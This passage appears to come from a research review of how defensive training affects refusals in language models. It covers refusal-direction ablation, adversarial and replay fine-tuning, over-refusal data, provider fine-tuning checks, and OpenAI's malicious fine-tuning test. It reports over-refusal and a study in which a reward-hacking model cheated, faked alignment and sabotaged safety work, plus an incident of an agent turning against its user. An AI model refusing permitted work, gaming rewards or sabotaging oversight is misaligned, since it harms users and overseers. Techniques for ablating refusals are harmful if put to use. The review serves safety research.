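RefusalGuard's loss penalises edits inside the refusal space, so a smaller drift in that space mainly confirms that the optimiser reduced the penalty. ProCon's loss fixes projections on training data, while the reported angle comes from separate harmful and harmless requests, but the two measures are still closely linked. The drop in attack success is the informative result in both studies. It shows that the penalty helps, but not that it helps by preserving the measured geometry.

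The penalties could work by restricting learning in general. A model that learns less from harmful examples will usually drift less and refuse more, even if the drift has no effect on refusal. RefusalGuard's lower accuracy on maths after harmful training is consistent with some general restriction on learning. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions. If this protected refusals just as well, the protection would not depend on targeting the refusal space. The ablations in the two papers mainly vary the strength, timing and location of the penalty.

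SafeHold avoids the circular measurement, but its safety terms could still be a common cause. They change weights throughout the model, so they could preserve refusals and the harmfulness direction without either causing the other. The study compares angles only for the undefended and fully defended models. Measuring the angles for the weaker versions of SafeHold too would show whether the angle varies with the degree of protection.

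In Asif and Amiri's experiment, projection size fell and attack success rose at each of the five later checkpoints. This also proves little, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will appear to move together. Comparing separately trained models is a stricter test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares 20 fine-tuned models and reports only a weak association between rotation of the refusal direction and overall decline, with some models declining despite a cosine near 1.

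Ruellan points out that neither the size of a refusal direction nor its angle establishes that it causes refusal. Interventions such as directional ablation can test directly whether it does.

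## What experiments that alter activations show about refusal after defensive training

Measuring a refusal direction can't show whether refusals depend on it, so researchers also alter the activations. Deleting the direction (directional ablation) tests whether the model needs it to refuse, and adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusals. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) look for both effects and count an intervention as successful only if the answer is still coherent.

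If deleting a direction from a model's activations makes it give coherent harmful answers instead of refusing, the refusals depended on that direction. Refusals that persist after the deletion are harder to interpret. For example, a toy model might refuse when either of the two numbers in its activation exceeds 1.5. Harmless requests have the activation (0, 0). In a concentrated version, every harmful request has the activation (2, 2). In a spread-out version, half of the harmful requests have (4, 0) and half have (0, 4). The average harmful activation is (2, 2) in both versions, so the measured refusal direction is the same.

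Deleting this direction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), so the concentrated version answers every request. It also turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2), so the spread-out version still refuses every harmful request.

### Safety supervision and logit matching

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used ablation to compare two ways of reusing stored safety examples during fine-tuning, a practice called replay. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, one after another. They added the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, with helpful answers. They kept only requests that the original model had handled correctly.

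The loss has a separate term for each way of using these examples:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\bigl(z_\theta(v) - z_{\theta_0}(v)\bigr)^2$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the supplied answers, as in ordinary safety supervision. The last term, logit matching, penalises differences from the original model's logits, averaged over the tokens of the supplied answers. A logit $z(v)$ is the raw score a model gives token $v$ before it turns the scores into probabilities.

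The two terms have different targets. For example, if the original model would start its answer with the first word of the supplied refusal 60% of the time, logit matching keeps that probability at 60%, while supervision pushes it towards 100%.

Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The "hard" prompts are 500 harmless requests from OR-Bench that models are especially likely to refuse. The last column covers 250 harmless requests from another test, XSTest.

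| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: hard prompts refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: hard prompts refused | Llama: XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Supervision | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Logit matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
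| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Supervision made Mistral far safer, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Logit matching mostly preserved the models' original behaviour, including its faults, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three-quarters of the hard harmless ones.

Compared with supervision alone, combining the two terms cut Llama's refusals of XSTest prompts by more than half and barely changed attack success. It lowered Mistral's over-refusal by only six points. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples lowered Mistral's over-refusal by a further 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

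Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, despite the wide gaps in over-refusal. A control that matched batching and the number of training steps came within 3.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning on attack success, so differences in these two factors don't explain the results.

Without safety examples, the attack success rate against Llama was 10.4% after training on the science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A task that looks fairly safe on its own can therefore do more damage to an already fine-tuned model.

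### Deleting each model's own refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then computed a new refusal direction for each fine-tuned model and deleted it while the model answered 60 harmful requests. They had not used these requests to compute the direction. Their measure of dependence is the share of refusals that the deletion removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate with the direction deleted}}{\text{refusal rate without the deletion}}$$

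| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Refusal rate before deletion | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral, supervision | 0.718 | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral, logit matching | 0.976 | 70% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 64% | 65% |
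| Llama, supervision | 0.827 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, logit matching | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 95% | 54% |

On both models, supervision gave the lowest attack success rate and rotated the refusal direction furthest from the original. In Mistral, supervision rotated the direction by about 44 degrees, training on the tasks alone by about 43, and logit matching by about 13. Yet the attack success rate was 1.0% with supervision and 69.6% with training on the tasks alone, so a model can become much safer or much less safe with about the same amount of rotation. The smaller rotation under logit matching is unsurprising, because that method trains the model to reproduce the original's outputs.

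The deletion results are more striking on Llama, where deleting the direction removed 71% of refusals after logit matching, about the same as in the original model. After supervision it removed only 6%, even though the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests. This gap held across three random seeds for one task order and was already present after the first task. The gap was similar in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, where deletion removed 59% of refusals after logit matching and 15% after supervision.

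The percentages make the difference on Mistral look larger than it is, because the models started from different refusal rates. The deletion lowered the refusal rate by about 19 percentage points after supervision and 22 after logit matching. Even in the original Mistral, it removed less than half of the refusals, so it was a weak test. The negative figure for the model trained only on the tasks means that the model refused about three more of the 60 requests after the deletion.

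The apparent strength of a defence can also depend on which refusal direction is removed. Abbas and colleagues took a direction from each of three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested the effect of removing it from all three. The direction from the version trained with disturbed layer-4 activations eliminated the most refusals in every version. That version also refused more often after the ordinary model's direction was removed than after its own was, so testing it only with the ordinary model's direction would have overstated its resistance to ablation.

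### Refusal during R2D2 training

Comparing finished models cannot show when refusals changed. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2, which they ran on ordinary conversations and a continually updated pool of adversarial prompts. They trained the base model with LoRA, and a second copy on the same conversations without the adversarial training.

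The researchers tested each checkpoint with a fixed set of prompts made by GCG, the search method that R2D2 trains against. At three checkpoints, they also ran a new GCG search against the current R2D2 model. Three people rated the usefulness of answers to 60 harmless requests without knowing which checkpoint had produced each answer.

| Step | R2D2: attack success, fixed prompts | R2D2: attack success, new prompts | R2D2: XSTest prompts refused | R2D2: answers at least partly helpful | Ordinary training: attack success, fixed prompts |
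|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | Not reported | 100.0% | Not reported | 57.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 57.8% |

At step 50 the model blocked every attack, but it also refused every harmless XSTest prompt and gave no helpful answers, so its perfect attack score does not show whether it could recognise harm. As it began to answer harmless requests again, attacks began to succeed. By step 500 only 25.0% of the answers were fully helpful, and new GCG prompts succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed ones. R2D2 still did better than ordinary training against the fixed prompts, but Lan and colleagues did not run new attacks on the ordinary model, so it is unknown whether R2D2 also does better against new attacks.

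### Where refusal control moved

Lan and colleagues also looked for the direction that best controlled refusal at each checkpoint. They computed candidate directions at five token positions and many layers, leaving out the last fifth. They discarded any direction whose deletion changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.10. They scored the rest by how far adding or deleting them moved activations between the harmful and harmless groups.

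The best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in layer 0, at the start of the network, at steps 250 and 500. Its score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 between steps 100 and 250, so the early-layer direction was a much weaker control than the late-layer one. Later layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, but directions there might fail the limit on side effects, so the apparent move may depend partly on where the researchers set that limit. The model with ordinary training had shifted to an early layer by step 50 and was much easier to attack, so the shift alone is not a sign of robustness.

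To test whether refusal had spread over more directions, Lan and colleagues stacked the activation differences from all the layers and positions into a matrix and computed its effective rank. With $\sigma_i$ as the singular values, which measure the matrix's strength along perpendicular directions,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Bigr), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

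The effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally strong, and 1.22 when one has 95% of the squared strength and the other has 5%. The measured values stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 for both kinds of training, which Lan and colleagues take as evidence against any expansion into more dimensions.

That conclusion is too broad, because each row of the matrix is an average over many requests. The concentrated and spread-out versions of the toy model have the same average, so they would get the same effective rank. The measure can show that the averages line up across layers and positions, but it can't show whether the model uses different directions for different harmful requests.

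Deleting the selected direction made the model refuse more, the opposite of the usual effect. At step 500, attack success fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, and refusals of XSTest prompts rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Deleting the three strongest directions in the same layer lowered attack success to zero and raised XSTest refusals to 96.8%. The direction influences the model's behaviour, but the model can refuse without it. The deletion may destroy information that later layers use to classify a request as harmless.

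Lan and colleagues did not delete random directions for comparison, so some of the effect could come from general disruption to the early layers. But in the ordinary model, deleting three early-layer directions lowered attack success only from 57.8% to 48.8% and hardly changed refusals of harmless prompts.

At step 50, deleting three directions reduced refusals of XSTest prompts from 100% to 0%, but every answer to the 60 harmless requests was then empty or nonsensical. Counting refusals alone would have made the deletion look like a fix for over-refusal.

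The study traced a detailed sequence of changes in one base model, using one random seed and LoRA training, so R2D2 may affect other models differently. The study also doesn't establish how the R2D2 model that Mazeika and colleagues trained in 2024 behaves.

### Varied refusal openings

Training data may determine how concentrated refusals become. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the fact that many refusals begin with the same word. Suppose the wanted first token for request $i$ is $r_i$. The gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the last-layer activation is

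$$g_i = W p_i - w_{r_i}$$

where $p_i$ contains the model's predicted probabilities, $W$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and $w_{r_i}$ is the column for the wanted token. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term $-w_{\text{I}}$. Training then tends to push the activations for all harmful requests in a similar direction.

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, a matrix's total squared size divided by its squared size along its strongest direction:

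$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

Each row of the matrix is one harmful request's activation minus the average harmless activation. Because the harmful requests are not averaged together, the matrix's stable rank differs between the two versions of the toy model: it is 1 for the concentrated version and 2 for the spread-out one.

For a matrix that records only the target first tokens, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, about 1.4 if 70% do, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens.

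Varied text does not necessarily produce equal variety inside the model. Labunets proves a bound on how much the stable rank of the gradients can change between layers, but the bound is loose, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem. For a linear map fitted to measured gradients, the bound allows a change of more than 200-fold, whereas the measured change was roughly twofold.

In the best of these experiments, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open chat model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, divided as equally as possible. Labunets compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, so that they started from similar refusal rates. More varied openings gave activations with a higher stable rank and made deleting one direction less effective at reducing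 refusals. Across all of training, deleting a direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

All the models trained on the same questions, so the questions can't explain the difference. A separate test on an unchanged model found the same pattern, but it compared different sets of harmful requests, and the effect on refusals was slight.

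Varying the openings is an easy change to safety supervision, but the evidence for it is still early. The model has only about one billion weights, and Labunets computed each direction from the same questions used to test it. The experiment also deleted only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusals over four directions, deleting all four might work as well as deleting one did before. The models also needed different amounts of training to reach the 60% level, and with eight or sixteen openings the deletion became less effective later in training. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

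The finding suggests one explanation for the Llama result in the replay study. The supervised refusals in that study came from WildJailbreak, and Labunets found that refusals in this dataset open in more varied ways than OLMo's own. Supervision may have taught Llama these varied openings, while logit matching preserved its usual ones. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would be incomplete, because Mistral trained on refusals from the same source and changed much less.

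### Why the internal effect is still unclear

Models differ in how much one direction controls refusal, even without extra defensive training. Wang and colleagues compared interventions with one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. But *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that deleting one direction suppressed refusals in smaller Qwen3 models but was not enough in those with 8 billion weights or more, whatever method the researchers used to find the direction.

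*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a similar problem with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Deleting one direction increased harmful answers in all four models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so the deletion didn't cleanly isolate refusal.

How well directions control refusal also depends on why the model refuses. When Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, even five directions did not fully control the refusals. A model that over-refuses after safety supervision may likewise refuse for several reasons, and a direction computed from harmful requests may not capture them all.

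The result can also depend on which layer and token position researchers choose. Cao and colleagues' frozen probe kept 97% to 113% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, but a median of 38% at the last formatting token in models whose refusals had weakened. Some of that loss is unrelated to safety, because a probe for request length also became less accurate there. Weakened models began to differ from the others at a layer 30% to 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

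In OLMo-2-1B, directions from layers 7 to 10 of 16 had the largest effect on refusals, and those from earlier layers had almost none. Testing a direction from the wrong layer can therefore make refusals look resistant to deletion when they still depend on a single direction at another layer. This could explain the Llama result even if refusal did not spread across several directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always took Llama's direction from layer 12, which earlier work had identified as effective in the original model. Layer 12 probably remains a good choice after logit matching, which keeps the model close to the original, but supervision may have moved the refusal mechanism to another layer.

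When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, refusals persisted for roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Yet a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly. Refusals that survive a deletion may therefore mean that the deleted direction came from too narrow a set of requests, and one direction could still control most of them.

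Some refusal mechanisms may become active only after others are deleted. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, broke activations down into thousands of features and searched for those that refusals depended on. Most of the features they identified were inactive on the relevant requests, but some of these became active and helped preserve the refusal when the researchers deleted others. Studying an unaltered model would not reveal this backup role.

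Over-refusal can also make a model look robust. If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests for the same reason, the signal they share cancels out of the difference between their average activations, so deleting that difference leaves the refusals in place. This probably doesn't explain the whole Llama result. After supervision, the model refused only about a quarter of the harmless XSTest requests used to compute its direction, so most of the signal should have survived the subtraction.

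### An experiment to separate the explanations

If a model still refuses after a deletion, refusal may have moved to another layer, spread over several directions or become so broad that it no longer depends on whether a request is harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say that telling the first two apart requires tests across layers and with several directions.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train the same model with and without a defence, using several random seeds. They would also train a control model for the same number of extra steps on harmless examples. They would then compare versions with similar over-refusal rates, for example by adjusting the share of harmless safety examples. For each version, they would select the best refusal direction from all layers and positions using one set of requests, and test it on another. They would also delete several directions together,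 and compare the results with deleting the same number of random directions. At every stage, they would check whether answers were coherent and whether the model still helped with harmless requests.

If the refusals had moved to a new direction, deleting that direction would remove most of them. If they had spread across several directions, deleting any one would remove few refusals, and deleting several together would remove most. If broad refusal had caused the apparent resistance, the defended model's advantage would shrink once over-refusal rates were equal. Under a similar standard from Lan and colleagues, a model with genuine backup mechanisms should keep refusing after one control is deleted, while remaining useful.

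Deletion experiments can show what refusals depend on after training, but not why ordinary fine-tuning weakened them. To test that, researchers could take a model that has lost some of its refusals and restore its activations along the refusal direction to their original size. The lost component would explain much of the damage if the model again refused harmful requests and still answered harmless ones normally, and if an equally large change in a random direction had no such effect.

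## Evidence from fine-tuning services and released models

Most experiments on defensive training use open models with a few billion parameters, and the researchers control every step. Companies that sell fine-tuning or release large models publish much less. They mainly describe checks before and after training, and rarely mention defences in the training itself.

### Checks by fine-tuning providers

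Microsoft screens the customer's data and then tests the finished model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated guide that covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, a job fails before training starts if the data contain violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, an automated system simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the model gives too many, the customer can't deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds. None of the four categories names fraud or malicious code, so a model that had lost its refusals only on those topics might pass.

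OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a broader test of the finished model, covering 13 categories that include advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. OpenAI blocks a model that fails any category and tells the customer which ones it failed. It suggests that customers consult its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for areas where they could add training data. OpenAI therefore leaves any safety supervision to the customer.

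The guide doesn't mention data screening, but customers have run into it. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it. Another user's job log, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, records a check that ran after training. The check's name suggests that it measures refusals, but doesn't indicate whether it looks for too few, too many or both.

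Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's guide describes adding safety examples, penalising drift or changing the training in any other way to preserve refusals. The companies may do some of this without disclosing it. Outsiders who test a fine-tuned commercial model therefore can't tell how much of its remaining safety comes from the original training and how much from an undisclosed defence.

Amazon comes closest to offering safety supervision as part of the service. In *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a product that lets customers continue training Amazon's Nova models from an early, middle or late stage of development. Customers can blend their own examples with samples from the datasets Amazon used to fine-tune Nova, and AWS lists "responsible AI" among the categories on offer, alongside maths, planning and others. AWS presents the blending as a general measure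 that can help preserve performance and prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training.

Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that this should be a good source of safety examples, because the examples may come from the same datasets as the original safety data. But the documents give no attack success or over-refusal rates, so the benefit is unknown. An early checkpoint may also have little refusal behavior, in which case a customer who starts from it would be using the examples to teach refusal rather than preserve it.

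Amazon describes only checks for models fine-tuned on Bedrock, which also hosts other companies' models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may run harm classifiers on the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models. Automated tests can also fail a fine-tuning job if the model's answers are inconsistent with the original developer's terms. Amazon may bill the customer for the failed job, whereas Microsoft waives the charge.

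*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded that current defences against misuse of fine-tuning services are ineffective.

Testing the finished model is more promising when customers weaken refusals by accident. It measures the result, whatever the cause, and a provider can repeat it after each round of fine-tuning. Repeated testing matters because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the same model more than once, and in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments a task that did little damage on its own did much more after two others. The test must include requests in the format of the customer's task, because An and colleagues found that these revealed failures that plain requests missed. The guides don't say whether providers include such requests, so customers need to test with them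 themselves.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the closure of self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, although their existing models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. By contrast, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote for Microsoft that current customers could keep training both models, and that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of them.

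### Reward hacking in Anthropic's coding tasks

Developers also risk damaging a model during their own training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might make its program exit early so that the grading software records a pass.

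The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became misaligned in ways the tasks had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

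Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed it. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

The study also tested inoculation prompting by adding a single line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for reward hacking that its other measures miss.

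This is unusually direct evidence that a form of defensive training is in commercial use. It also extends the earlier results on inoculation prompting, which came mostly from fine-tuning on fixed answers, to reinforcement learning on a developer's own tasks. But the 75% to 90% reduction was measured in the experimental model, not in a released Claude model. The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary production training would cause such misalignment. Some prompts might still bring out the misalignment, as they did in Tan and colleagues' inoculated models.

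### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company that releases a model's weights can't screen the data people use to fine-tune it or block the resulting model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much harm the model could do if someone fine-tuned it for that purpose. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call such fine-tuning "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

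They tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

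The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both areas under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

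The test estimates what the model can do once its safeguards no longer matter. Suppose two models have the same knowledge of biology, but fine-tuning removes the refusals of one in 10 steps and those of the other in 2,000. If the testers train both for long enough, they will get about the same score. The test would therefore miss a large difference in how durable their refusals are, which the hardening experiments are meant to measure.

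A defence that suppresses dangerous knowledge could lower the score. TAR, for example, kept a model's accuracy on biosecurity questions low after most of the attacks in its developers' tests. Measuring such an effect in gpt-oss would have required OpenAI to apply the same malicious fine-tuning to hardened and unhardened versions of the model. The published summary describes no such comparison, so the favourable result is evidence that the model's abilities are limited, not that any defence worked.

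This is arguably more useful for a release decision. No hardening method has proved reliable against continued training, so a cautious developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals. The estimate still depends on the strength of the attack used to produce it. Others may later find better training methods or data, and the developer can't recall the weights. A comparison with other models also becomes less informative as those models improve. OpenAI plans to remove o3 from its API on 11 December 2026.

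OpenAI has applied its earlier worst-case estimate to at least one later release, described in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. These models are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text according to a written policy, without additional biological or cybersecurity data. Applying the estimate to them is reasonable because the original test had already allowed for much more harmful fine-tuning of the same models. A new and more capable base model would need its own test. No such test seems to have been published for the leading open-weight models of 2026.

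### Misuse training as a possible cause of misalignment

Defensive training could also make an agent start acting against its user partway through a long task. Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate would show this.

*Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, November 2026) argues that strong training against misuse can cause this kind of behaviour. According to simeon_c, a model must be far more suspicious than any person to resist persistent and sophisticated jailbreaks, and this suspicion spreads to legitimate work near the forbidden topics. simeon_c expects this to produce local misalignment, including "Omohundro drives", which are tendencies, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that would help with almost any goal.

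An incident involving simeon_c's co-founder, known as Davidad, prompted the essay. Davidad met what simeon_c calls a functional equivalent of "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that", an allusion to the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. simeon_c considers the behaviour misaligned, attributes it directly to safety guardrails, and notes that similar incidents have been concentrated around cybersecurity. The essay doesn't name the model, give its instructions or describe its actions step by step.

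If the account is accurate, this one case shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often or why. The model might have misread its instructions, or picked up the behaviour from reward hacking or some other part of its training. Cybersecurity work could also produce more conflicts for reasons unrelated to misuse training, since it often involves unclear permissions and actions that would be crimes in another setting.

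Some experiments on defensive training make part of the argument plausible. The model trained in *CHASE* refused most harmless questions about fictional characters after learning to resist jailbreaks, so refusal can spread from harmful requests to harmless ones that share their style. But refusing too much is different from working against a user. Anthropic's study found sabotage after narrow training, although that training rewarded cheating rather than refusal. Self-RedTeam also made Llama-3.1-8B much harder to jailbreak without making it refuse more of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so adversarial training doesn't inevitably cause excessive refusal.

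simeon_c proposes three studies and says that the right policy depends on their results:

- Researchers would give a model a series of prompts, from closely related to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour at each distance. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near the topic.
- OpenAI and Anthropic would work out what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved their models. If closed models were behind more than half, simeon_c would remove the cyber safeguards built into the models.
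- Developers would compare models with weaker and stronger built-in safeguards, each combined with content filters of varying strictness.

The third study is the most informative because it varies the suspected cause. Ideally, its models would share a base and differ only in their misuse training. The first study would need a control, such as a model without misuse training, to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the subject. The second can't settle whether safeguards are worth keeping, because a list of successful attacks shows how often safeguards failed but leaves out the attacks they prevented.

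simeon_c's current best guess goes well beyond this evidence. It is to remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that shut down an agent, while spreading defensive tools widely. For biology, simeon_c would keep the separate classifiers but drop the safeguards trained into the model. The essay acknowledges that this would give less skilled attackers more help, and holds only weakly the further suspicion that filters alone could cause the problem. Moving protection from the model to a classifier would avoid the supposed side effect of misuse training, but it would not help with released weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.
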